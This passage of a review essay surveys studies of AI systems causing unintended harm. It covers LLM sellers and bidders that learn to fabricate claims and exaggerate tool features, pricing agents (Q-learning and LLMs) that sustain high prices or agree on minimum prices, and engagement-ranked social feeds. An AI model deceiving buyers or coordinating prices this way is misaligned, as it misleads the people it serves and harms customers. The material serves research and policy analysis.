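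El and Zou tested the gain in persuasiveness on real people only for Llama's sales pitches. The trained model won 520 of 925 comparisons, almost exactly the number predicted by the simulated audience. That result doesn't show that people chose its pitches because of the false claims, or that customers would come back after learning the claims were false.

How much such training reduces a small model's truthfulness, if at all, therefore depends on the model, the task and the audience. The increases in populism and misleading sales claims are the most credible because they appeared with both audiences. El and Zou suggest that real users might discourage fabrication because they can draw on outside knowledge. The effects could be stronger or weaker in larger models.

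### Bidders that revise their own instructions

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used larger models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents competed for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each agent knew its own real abilities, but the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the agents said. After a session, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions.

Without permission to deceive, the six models won 2% to 10% of contracts before this revision and 20% to 48% after it. The share of sessions with at least one falsehood rose much less, from between 84% and 94% to between 90% and 98%, because it was already high. Deceptive content also became more frequent within sessions, rising from 64% to 78% of turns for GPT-5.

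Ying and colleagues' experiment can't establish their claim that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, because it involved a single round of revision and no population in which honest bidders could spread or die out. When the researchers told agents to revise their instructions towards honesty, Gemini won every contract, although about 40% of its turns were still deceptive, so an agent could win without becoming more deceptive. In new scenarios, however, Qwen won every contract with the strategy it had revised towards deception and 67% with the one it had revised towards honesty.

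### Sellers that write for other machines

In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used 20 working software tools from an online store, because it is hard to know how much a lie about an invented product would harm a real buyer. Ten of the tools collect data from Amazon and ten from Instagram. They ran every tool on every product or account they planned to ask about, so they knew which of 360 questions per platform each tool could answer. An AI agent wrote each tool's description, up to 300 characters long, and buyer agents chose a tool from the descriptions alone. All the tools had the same price, which ruled out price coordination.

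The sellers' only stated objective was to be chosen more often, and they could rewrite their descriptions 19 times. All five models tested as sellers began to claim that their tools provided more kinds of data, including some that the tools usually failed to deliver. Tang and colleagues call this "toolflation". Under four of the models it stayed mild, and buyers did about as well as before or better, because longer lists of features helped them identify good tools.

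The fifth model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, made far more claims that the sellers' own evidence contradicted, and its sellers copied the most popular descriptions until the tools sounded alike. Buyers then mostly chose whichever tool was listed first. The share of their questions that were answered fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, where random choice would have given 28%, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram. Buyers chose tools that could answer almost nothing between a quarter and two fifths of the time.

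Replacing one model with another changed a great deal here, although all five had the same incentives and instructions. Critch's agent-agnostic account implies that replacing a participant should change little, so this result supports the view of Christiano and others that the character of the AI systems matters. Adding a single sentence that asked sellers to claim only data their tool returns also made Gemini's exaggeration mild.

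But Tang and colleagues used the same model for all ten sellers in each market, so honest models never competed with dishonest ones. A company with a poor tool would have a reason to choose the model that exaggerates most and to leave out the sentence about accuracy. Competition among companies could then select for dishonest sellers even if most available models were honest. A market in which companies could switch between several seller models would test this.

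### Making honesty pay

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated marketplace in which AI merchants listed products and competed for buyers. Although the merchants were told to be honest, under competitive pressure they invented features in 63% to 80% of their listings, depending on the model. The platform couldn't verify these claims and saw only complaints, some of which came from buyers who hadn't been misled.

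A penalty proportional to complaints would also hurt honest merchants. Yang and colleagues instead reduce a merchant's reputation by

P = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the merchant's complaint rate, r is its current reputation between 0 and 1, and c sets the overall severity. The platform ignores complaints up to the level τ, which it estimates from the rates that honest sellers typically receive. The factor 1 + λr makes the penalty harsher for trusted sellers, because buyers scrutinize their claims less and so complain less about each lie. The model's settings are about 0.075 for τ and 3.6 for λ. A merchant with complaints from 5% of buyers loses nothing. If 17.5% complain, a merchant with a perfect reputation loses 4.6 times as much as one with the worst.

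This penalty protects buyers even when merchants keep lying, because a lower reputation reduces their sales. To change the merchants' behaviour, Yang and colleagues added a short reminder, sent only after a merchant's reputation had fallen, to reconsider whatever might have hurt sales. All the models tested invented features much less often when lying reduced their sales, but merchants kept inventing them in a comparison market where lying didn't affect reputation. Together, the penalty and the reminder closed most of the gap in buyers' welfare between a market without the penalty and one where the platform knows the truth.

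Like the aligned copies in Lo and Zhao's model, these merchants serve people because people reward them for it. The reward can only be as accurate as the complaints. A buyer who never learns that a shirt isn't organic has nothing to complain about, so that lie is still profitable.

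## Do pricing algorithms raise prices without being told to?

Pricing software can harm customers by keeping prices above the competitive level, without the false claims that the AI merchants and toolmakers in the previous section used to win buyers. Economists have measured this harm more thoroughly than most other unintended harms that AI systems might cause. The software also does what its owner wants, which is to make a profit, and customers pay for it through higher prices.

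### The temptation to undercut

Suppose two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 each to make, and 100 people a day consider buying one. If both charge $1.47, they are in equilibrium, meaning neither can earn more by changing only its own price. If both charge $1.92, they earn as much as a monopolist who owned both firms would. The table shows their daily profits, calculated from a demand formula that several of the studies in this section use.

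| | B charges $1.47 | B charges $1.92 |
|---|---|---|
| A charges $1.47 | A earns $22, B earns $22 | A earns $37, B earns $12 |
| A charges $1.92 | A earns $12, B earns $37 | A earns $34, B earns $34 |

If they compete for only one day, A earns more at $1.47 whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They earn $22 each, although they could have earned $34. Customers benefit from this rivalry. At the lower price, 94 of the 100 people buy something, compared with 73 at the higher price.

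If the sellers compete every day, A also has to consider how B will respond to a price cut. Suppose B charges $1.92 but responds to any cut by charging $1.47 for one day. If A undercuts B, it gains $3 that day and loses $12 the next, so it earns more by leaving its price alone. Economists call this *tacit collusion* because the sellers don't have to speak to each other. Many use "collusion" only for high prices that sellers sustain through rewards and punishments, not for those that result from mistakes.

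### Programs that learned to punish

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let pairs of programs set prices in this market. The programs used Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. Each could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the last price that each seller had charged. For every combination of remembered prices and next price, 3,375 in all, a program kept an estimate of its long-run profit. At first it chose prices at random. Over time, it more and more often chose the price with the highest estimate. After each round it updated one estimate:

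new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate for the next round)

This can discourage price cuts. Suppose both sellers charge $1.92 and A's program estimates that undercutting B is worth $600 in the long run. The program cuts A's price and earns $37 that round. If B usually responds with a low price, the program's best estimate for the next round may be only $500, which lowers its estimate for undercutting to about $587. If B usually does nothing, the best estimate for the next round may be $680, which raises the estimate for undercutting to about $612. A's program can therefore learn to avoid price cuts without having any concept of a threat.

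The trained programs captured 70% to 90% of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented. With typical settings, they captured 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. To find out what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program then cut its price too, and in most cases both prices returned to their old level after five to seven rounds. More than 95% of the time, the forced cut reduced the long-run profit of the program that made it.

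The method is slow. With mid-range settings, the programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle, or 97 years for a shop that changed its prices every hour. Prices began to rise much earlier, but few firms would put up with years of random pricing.

### Punishment or too little experimenting

High prices could also come from poor learning. According to Hadfield and Koh, Abada and Lambin suggested in 2023 that learning programs may collude because they explore too little, and that forcing them to explore pushes prices towards the competitive level. A program that rarely tries a low price may never learn that it is profitable. Hansen, Misra and Pai described a related problem in 2021. If two identical programs always try low prices at the same time, neither learns what it would gain by undercutting the other.

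The difference between the two explanations matters because a cleverer rival could bring prices down by undercutting sellers who have merely failed to explore other prices, but would not profit from undercutting sellers who punish price cuts.

Calvano and colleagues have good evidence of punishment in their own programs. When they removed the programs' memory, which makes punishment impossible, profits fell almost to the competitive level. They also calculated that, with their main settings, a program could have gained only about 0.2% on average by switching to the best possible reply to its rival. But Abada and Lambin obtained high prices from programs that retained too little information to punish a rival. So each explanation is right about some programs, and we can't tell which one applies from a high price alone.

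### High prices without threats or mistakes

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that prices can stay high even when no seller threatens to punish competitors and every seller optimizes its own revenue. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) brought this work to a wider audience.

In their model, the first seller installs a *no-regret* algorithm. In the long run, such an algorithm earns at least about as much as the best fixed price would have earned against the prices its rival actually charged. The second seller then chooses a pricing plan with this algorithm already in place.

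In a simplified example, two sellers offer the same product, which costs nothing to make. Customers will pay up to $10 and always buy from the cheaper seller. Every day the second seller tosses a coin and charges either $4.90 or $10, whatever the first seller has done.

| First seller's price | When it makes the sale | Its average revenue per customer |
|---|---|---|
| $4.89 | Every day | $4.89 |
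| $7.00 | Half the days | $3.50 |
| $9.99 | Half the days | $5.00 |

The algorithm settles on $9.99. Customers pay $9.99 on half the days and $4.90 on the other half, or about $7.45 on average, although competition should push the price close to zero. The first seller isn't making a mistake, because $9.99 is its best price. The second seller earns $2.45 per customer, far more than it would in a price war. The coin flip can't work as a threat either, because it doesn't depend on what anyone does.

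The theorem covers any no-regret algorithm and any plan for the second seller that earns at least as much as choosing prices at random. It guarantees that prices stay above a fixed fraction of the monopoly price. The fraction in the proof is small, but numerical work suggests the true fraction is about 74%.

The model has only two sellers and a fixed number of customers. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also found that prices fall to the competitive level when both sellers use certain common no-regret algorithms. The risk of high prices is greatest when one seller commits to a learning program and the other adapts to it. A shop that installs standard software and leaves it running might give its rival the chance to adapt in this way.

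### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) didn't know which stations had adopted it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software arrived. Because local conditions that affect a station's profits might also lead it to adopt the software, they relied on adoption decisions made at each brand's headquarters, which should depend less on conditions around any one station.

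In a working-paper version, Assad and coauthors report that adopting the software raised margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. Where exactly two stations competed, margins stayed the same if one adopted it and rose by 28% if both did. Harrington (2024) quotes a later version, which found that margins in groups of three stations rose only if all three adopted. The study appeared in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2024.

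If the software had raised margins only by forecasting demand better, it should also have helped stations without competitors and stations whose competitors hadn't adopted it. The pattern therefore points to weaker competition, but it doesn't show whether the programs punished price cuts, tried too few prices or did something else, because the study inferred adoption from prices and had no view of how the software worked. Harrington adds that many German stations used software from one supplier, a2i Systems, so some neighbouring rivals may have had the same product.

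### Language models arrive already trained

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) replaced the slow Q-learning programs with GPT-4. The instructions directed each agent to maximize long-run profit and did not mention collusion or price wars. The agents received past prices and their own sales and profits, and they wrote notes for themselves between rounds. Nobody told them that their competitor was a machine. Within 300 rounds, prices rose well above the competitive level.

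Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions had large effects. One set of instructions reminded the agents not to do anything that undermined profit, while another mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. The first led to higher prices than the second and to near-monopoly profits. A third set told the agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which in theory should make future punishment matter less. The average price with this set was $1.69, the same as with the second.

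The agents' notes sometimes warned against price wars. A model's explanation of its behaviour may not be the real reason for it, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the notes affected prices. They reset the simulation to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's notes with such a warning. The agent then set substantially higher prices, while notes that recommended undercutting had the opposite effect. Concern about price wars, or at least text expressing it, was therefore part of the cause of the high prices.

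In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price was $1.79 and each seller earned about $27, roughly halfway between the competitive level of $22 and the monopoly level of $34 in the table above. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), language models replaced human participants in writing complete pricing rules in advance, and GLM-5's rules led to higher prices than those of any human group.

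### When competitors use different models

Because real competitors may buy their software from different companies, Lee (2026) simulated markets with four sellers that ran on cheap versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. In four markets, all the sellers used the same model. In six, two sellers used one model and two used another, and in the last, each seller used a different model. Lee ran each market 20 times, for 200 rounds each time, and the sellers couldn't communicate.

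With four sellers, the competitive price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05. The second column of the table shows how much of the difference between competitive and monopoly profit the sellers captured. The last column shows how well customers did, on a scale from 0% under monopoly to 100% under competition.

| Sellers | Extra profit captured | Average price | Customers' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
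| Four Claude | 79% | $1.91 | 21% |
| Four Gemini | 72% | $2.29 | −19% |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | $1.51 | 76% |
| Four GPT | −15% | $2.62 | −11% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | $2.08 | −1% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | $1.82 | 32% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | $1.56 | 69% |
| One of each | 2% | $1.41 | 94% |

The GPT sellers earned low profits because their prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying. None of the 20 runs settled. An investigator who looked only at profits would have missed the high prices and might have wrongly concluded that the sellers were competing.

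Gemini sellers always opened at $3.00 and Claude sellers at $2.50. Prices fell over about 30 rounds and then mostly stopped changing. After that, sellers punished undercutting only weakly. When a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers lowered their price in the next round 22% of the time and Claude sellers 18%. A seller that dropped to $1.50 while the other three stayed at $2.05 would have raised its profit by about 70%. The high prices seem to have lasted partly because no seller tried a large enough cut, which is closer to Abada and Lambin's explanation than to Calvano's.

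The DeepSeek sellers took some advantage of this. When they competed with Gemini, they charged an average of $1.79 against Gemini's $1.85 and captured 87% of the extra profit per seller, compared with 59% for the Gemini sellers. The sellers that kept the price up thus earned less than the ones that followed just below them. Fish and colleagues saw the same thing when they gave two competing agents different instructions.

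This suggests that competition could undo some of the harm. If firms copied the highest-earning seller in their market, they would tend to replace Gemini and Claude with DeepSeek, and four DeepSeek sellers charge only $1.51. Nobody has tested this, and a firm might instead look for a model that earns even more by following.

Mixing models doesn't reliably protect customers. Markets that combined Gemini and Claude produced more extra profit than markets with either model alone, and the mixed markets as a group were not significantly less collusive than the uniform ones. After Lee corrected for the number of comparisons, only the market with one of each model differed clearly from its uniform counterparts, and only on one of two tests. Lee also used only one set of instructions, and new versions of the models may behave differently. Still, the choice of model made a large difference, even with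 all the sellers pursuing the same goal. Like the case of the exaggerating toolmakers, this is evidence against the idea that it hardly matters who carries out the steps.

### Agents that can talk to each other

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents. The agents all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximize its own profit. When Anthropic gave them a private channel, one agent argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices.

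Without the channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. Anthropic counts this as collusion too. Matching is weaker evidence of collusion than an agreement, because competing sellers of identical goods also tend to end up at the same price. How far that price lies above cost distinguishes collusion from competition.

### Laws that look for an agreement

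Competition law was designed around evidence like the private messages. American courts have held that a violation of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, requires an agreement between competitors. Two merchants who meet to fix their prices break the law, but they generally don't if each watches the other's shop window and decides alone to keep prices high. One practical reason for this rule is that a court can order merchants to stop meeting but can hardly order them to ignore each other's prices.

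Pricing programs that learn separately can keep prices high by watching each other's prices, without exchanging messages and without any human intending it. The economist Timo Klein, whom Fish and colleagues quote, warned in 2020 that firms may not even know what strategy their algorithm has learned. Firms can't rely on asking the software, either. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a user into collusion, it answered that it wouldn't, although a version of GPT-4 had kept prices high in their experiment.

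In May 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior official at the US Justice Department, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Glad argued that a company can't claim to take competition law seriously if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. The warning gives firms a reason to examine their software, but it doesn't make separate learning by pricing algorithms an agreement.

A ban on algorithms that threaten competitors would cover the punishing programs but not the coin toss. Some researchers have proposed checking a seller's record for *swap regret* instead. A seller has swap regret if it could have earned more by consistently replacing one of its prices with another, for example by charging $1.80 every time it charged $1.90. In the models behind the proposal, average prices are competitive if both sellers in a market have almost no swap regret. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues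 show that it isn't enough for one seller to pass, so a regulator would have to check both, even though one may just be setting its prices by coin toss.

Looking for the party that led the price increase or profited from it doesn't work well either. In markets that mixed Gemini and DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers led the increase but gained less from it than the DeepSeek sellers, which charged lower prices.

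The operator of a marketplace may have more influence over prices than any seller. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) compares agents that always face the same rival with agents that an operator rematches among several. Keeping the same rival raised profits during training by 27% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. The firms don't choose which rivals their agents face, so the operator could lower prices by changing the matching, even if it never meant to raise them.

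### When competitors share a supplier

The legal problem is easier if competitors buy price recommendations from the same company. That company designed the software, signed a contract with each competitor and may hold confidential data from all of them, and a court can order it to change the product. Lawyers describe the supplier as a hub and its customers as spokes. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) discusses how such a hub could bring about collusion among its spokes.

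Rent-setting software is the best-known example. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. They alleged that RealPage collected confidential data from competing landlords and used it to recommend rents to each of them. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' confidential data when recommending rents, and to train its models on that data only once it is at least a year old. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, and at the end of 2025 the settlement still needed a judge's approval.

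New York and California also changed their laws. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 bars landlords from using software that combines data from several owners to coordinate rents. RealPage had already challenged it in court as a restriction on free speech. A California law in force since January 2026 covers shared pricing algorithms in all industries. It forbids using them as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and it forbids pressuring anyone to adopt the prices they recommend.

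Fisher (2025) summarizes the case for such software. Some evidence suggests that it makes rents respond faster to the market, which can lower rents in a downturn. In some theoretical models, better forecasts also tempt members of a cartel to undercut the agreed price when they expect high demand. But landlords could get at least some of these benefits from software that uses only public information and their own records, so the benefits don't settle whether competitors should pool confidential data.

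Both state laws mainly target suppliers and their customers, and do little about programs that learn separately. Competitors who happen to rent the same general-purpose language model fall between these two cases. Lee's four Claude sellers shared no data or pricing consultant, yet they captured 79% of the extra profit. The company that made the model is identifiable, but it didn't design the model to coordinate prices and receives no share of the sellers' gains.

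## Do recommender systems harm users whom no one means to harm?

When pricing software does harm, it costs customers money, which economists can count. Most social media is free, so researchers have to look for harm elsewhere, such as in how people feel about their political opponents or whether they wish a platform didn't exist.

On such a platform, the company's software, creators and users adjust to one another. The software's proxy objective is *engagement*, so it ranks posts by predictions such as how likely a user is to click, reply or share. In April 2023, for example, Twitter's software predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Creators want a large audience, so they make more of whatever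 the software ranks highly. Users click on some of what they see, and those clicks train the software for its next predictions.

### Guides and quarrels

Suppose 100 creators each publish one post a day, either a useful guide or a political quarrel. Users click on 20% of the guides they see and 30% of the quarrels. If asked the next day, they would rate seeing a guide at 5 points and seeing a quarrel at 1. The platform measures only clicks, and it gives each post an audience in proportion to its click rate.

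A quarrel therefore reaches one and a half times as many people as a guide, whatever the other creators do. Creators who care about reach switch to quarrels until nobody writes guides. The last column shows what users would get from a feed that showed the newest posts first.

| Creators who write quarrels | Quarrels in the ranked feed | Clicks per 100 posts seen | Value per post, ranked feed | Value per post, newest first |
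|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 25% | 33% | 23 | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 60% | 26 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| 75% | 82% | 28 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 100% | 30 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Each time a creator switches away from guides, the platform gets more clicks and its users get less value. A creator who goes back to guides loses a third of their audience and hardly changes anyone's feed.

Most of the damage comes from creators switching to quarrels. When half of them write quarrels, the ranking lowers the value of a post only from 3.0 to 2.6, whereas the switching eventually lowers it from 5 to 1. In the last row the two feeds are identical, so a researcher who turned off the ranking for a few users at that point would find no effect, although the ranking had caused the whole decline.

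The example overstates the problem, because real audiences get tired of quarrels and some creators care about more than reach. If people clicked on quarrels less as quarrels became more common, creators would stop switching to them once a quarrel got no more clicks than a guide.

*Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron and Krauth, 2022) calls this kind of competition an *exposure game*. Each creator picks the content that will get the most exposure, given the algorithm and what other creators are making. The paper suggests that companies compute the equilibria of this game before releasing an algorithm, to check whether it rewards the content they want. When Hron and Krauth tried this on film and music data, the variety of content depended strongly on how much the algorithm explored, meaning how often it recommended items whose appeal was uncertain.

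Creators may also specialize. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (2022) examines when they split into genres and when they all make the same kind of content. Creators in a single genre are like sellers of identical goods, who compete away most of their profit. Specialists face less direct competition because their products differ. Specialization could protect some of the guides, since a creator can earn a living from the minority of users who reliably click on guides.

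### What clicks leave out

A company might try to rank posts by their value to users, but it sees only what people do, which may differ from what they would choose on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a platform that tries to make its users as happy as possible but can still fail, because people often do things in the moment that they later regret.

Suppose a user gains 10 points from catching up with friends on an app, but then can't resist scrolling and loses half a point for each minute of it. As the company makes its posts more gripping, the scrolling grows from 10 minutes to 15 and then 19, and the value of the visit falls from 5 points to half a point. At 21 minutes the visit leaves the user worse off, and the user deletes the app. The company sees engagement rise steadily and then vanish. The 2022 model produces this kind of sudden quitting,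 termed going "cold turkey". In the model, other changes raise engagement and make users happier, so a company can't tell from engagement alone whether a change has made users happier or worse off.

### Asking users about their own feeds

Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter users click on with what they value on reflection. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the ten that Twitter's ranking would have shown first, and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. Users then judged all the tweets in random order. The comparison controls for whom people chose to follow, which earlier studies of angry posts often did not.

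The table shows the ranking's effect in standard deviations. On a measure with a bell-shaped distribution, an increase of 0.2 standard deviations would move someone from the middle to about the 58th percentile.

| Outcome | Ranked tweets compared with newest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
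| Reader wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

Twitter's own tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. The ranking therefore increased what Twitter measured while giving users political tweets they wanted less. Users slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, so the audit doesn't show that ranking generally serves people badly.

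Milli and colleagues also reranked the tweets by what users said they wanted. The new feeds were less angry and less partisan, but mainly because they left out tweets from the other side. Hostility towards users' opponents stayed about the same. Ranking tweets this way may therefore make feeds calmer without making them fairer to opponents.

The audit covers a single moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. It also can't measure how the ranking changes what creators write, because posts written to rank well appear in the newest-first feed too. If many creators write this way, the true effect of the ranking is larger than the table suggests.

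### Changing people's feeds

The largest experiments on feeds found little effect on users' politics. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave some users a newest-first feed in place of the ranked one, and they published the results in 2023. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the change substantially altered the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. A related experiment that reduced posts from like-minded sources also found no effect on polarization.

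These results count against the idea that ranked feeds quickly make people more extreme, or that turning them off quickly makes people less so. They don't show that ranking has no political effect. Milli and colleagues point out that the Meta experiments could not detect changes in what creators produce. All participants, whichever feed they had, read posts by people who were still writing to rank well.

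Gauthier and colleagues looked for another effect that might not show up when the ranked feed is switched off. In the summer of 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between a ranked feed and a newest-first feed. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 Americans to one or the other and paid them to keep using it for about seven weeks. About three quarters had been using the ranked feed before the study.

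People who switched from the newest-first feed to the ranked one used X more, and their views on policy and current events became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. For instance, they were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Those who switched the other way did not become less conservative. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

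The ranked feed showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organizations. People who switched to it began to follow conservative activists, and those accounts would have stayed in their feeds if they had switched back. By the end, their newest-first feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. This could explain why the Meta experiments found no effect, because their participants may already have been following accounts that the ranking had once promoted. However, people who had chosen a newest-first feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't observe.

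Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that X's feed algorithm shifted users' political opinions to the right in just seven weeks, though the shift was small by the usual conventions. A shift of opinion is not in itself a harm, and readers will disagree about whether this one is. It may also have been intended, since Elon Musk owned X. But Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a tilt towards right-wing content when Twitter introduced its ranking in 2016, well before Musk bought the company.

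In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) targeted one kind of post instead of the whole ranking. Their browser extension rearranged the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model identified political posts that expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. These posts made up about a tenth of an average feed. After three days with unchanged feeds, the extension moved such posts down for some people and added more of them for others for a week.

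People who saw 91% fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than a comparison group with unchanged feeds. Those who saw 23% more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each effect to about three years of change in American attitudes. The margins of error are wide, with the warming between 0.15 and 4.06 degrees. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so it can't show whether the effect lasted.

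The results conflict less than they first appear to, because a newest-first feed still contains plenty of hostile posts. Switching to one therefore changes people's exposure much less than removing nine tenths of those posts does. Hostile posts seem to make people more hostile, but nobody has measured how much ranking adds to their number by rewarding the people who write them. To measure this, a platform would have to change the ranking for a whole community, including those writers, and wait for them to respond.

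### Quitting alone and quitting together

In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) tested the argument that the market should punish a platform that makes people unhappy, because they can leave. They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The answers had real consequences, because students were told they might receive a real offer, at a random price, if their answers implied they would accept it. The researchers then asked about a deal in which all participating students at the university would give up the platform together.

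| Average for current users, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they need to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they need when others are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| What they would pay for everyone to quit, themselves included | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would rather everyone quit | 60% | 46% |

The first and third rows together show how the trap works. For the average TikTok user, being the only one on campus without it is $55 worse than using it, and using it is $24 worse than nobody on campus having it. Being left out is therefore $79 worse than nobody having it. A user who would prefer that TikTok didn't exist still has a good reason to open it every day, and a company or an economist who looked only at usage would conclude that it benefits the user.

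This is an externality like the delay on Pigou's narrow road, except that it falls on people who don't use the platform. When Bursztyn and colleagues included students who didn't use TikTok, the average payment for a campus without it rose from $24 to $43. Users who kept using a platform they wished didn't exist most often gave fear of missing out as their main reason. The students weren't just complaining about technology, since only 5% preferred a world without a maps app, compared with 57% for TikTok and 58% for Instagram.

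The evidence is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram, where the average payment is small and fewer than half of users would rather everyone quit. Answers also depended on the question. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, but 60% put a negative value on it when money was involved. The study covered students, who may care more than older people about keeping up with what their peers have seen.

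Better ranking wouldn't necessarily free users who are trapped on a platform because other people are there. The trap also weakens the threat that users will quit entirely, which might otherwise discipline a company that pursues engagement too hard.

### Simulated users

Experiments with browser extensions are expensive, and platforms increasingly restrict researchers' access, as *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) notes. Some researchers therefore simulate entire platforms. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) created 500 users with profiles drawn from an American election survey. They used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to choose each user's posts, reposts and follows.

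Familiar problems soon appeared. About 92% of links were between users with the same political affiliation. The most popular 10% of users had at least 75% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of reposts. More partisan users also tended to have slightly more followers, but this correlation averaged only 0.11 across the five runs and was close to zero in one of them.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without a complex recommendation algorithm. But their basic platform did use simple ranking, since half of each feed consisted of heavily reposted posts by strangers. The version that showed strangers' posts newest first is a better test. In that version, the most popular user averaged 56 followers instead of 203, so ranking by popularity explains much of the concentration of followers. The political clustering remained, and the link between partisanship and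 influence grew stronger.

They tried five other changes, including hiding follower counts and showing people more posts from the other side. Promoting posts that displayed empathy and reasoning reduced clustering the most, lowering the share of links within the same affiliation from 92% to 87%. It also concentrated attention on fewer posts.

In this simulation, users' own choices about whom to follow were enough to divide them, which is a reason not to blame ranking for every political divide online. But a language model playing a Republican may follow other Republicans more consistently than a real person would. Two other language models produced the same overall pattern, but this is only mildly reassuring because all the models could share the same stereotypes.

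### When a company knows

Harm from ranking is only partly structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, because a platform's owner can change its ranking for everyone, while no single driver on Pigou's roads can shorten the average journey. How much blame the owner deserves depends on what it knew and what it could have changed without losing its users to a rival.

Knowing about a harm is different from intending it. Suppose a company wants teenagers to spend more time on its app, and some of them lose sleep. The company isn't aiming for that, because it would earn just as much if they slept well. But once it knows, it has accepted their lost sleep in exchange for profit, and it can no longer excuse the harm by saying that no one intends it, even though that is still true.

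American courts began to examine such cases in 2026. In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable for harming a 20-year-old woman with products designed to keep her hooked. The jury awarded $6 million (Claims Journal, 2026). Both companies have appealed (Newsradio WFLA Orlando, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). A $375 million penalty against Meta in New Mexico, also in March, concerned online predators and has little bearing on ranking.

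The trial most likely to establish what Meta knew opened in Oakland in August. The states suing Meta alleged that it knew its products could hook children and lied about the danger, as Ruwitch (2026) reported in *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off*. Meta defended its safety practices as the best in the industry. The two sides settled in the second week, with Meta denying all wrongdoing, so no jury has decided whether the states were right about what the company knew.

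Meta agreed to pay up to about $17 billion over ten years and to change its apps for users under 18. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day, a ban on displaying like counts, and the option of a feed without personalized ranking. The limit drops to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms. About $5 billion of the payment also depends on rivals joining, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*.

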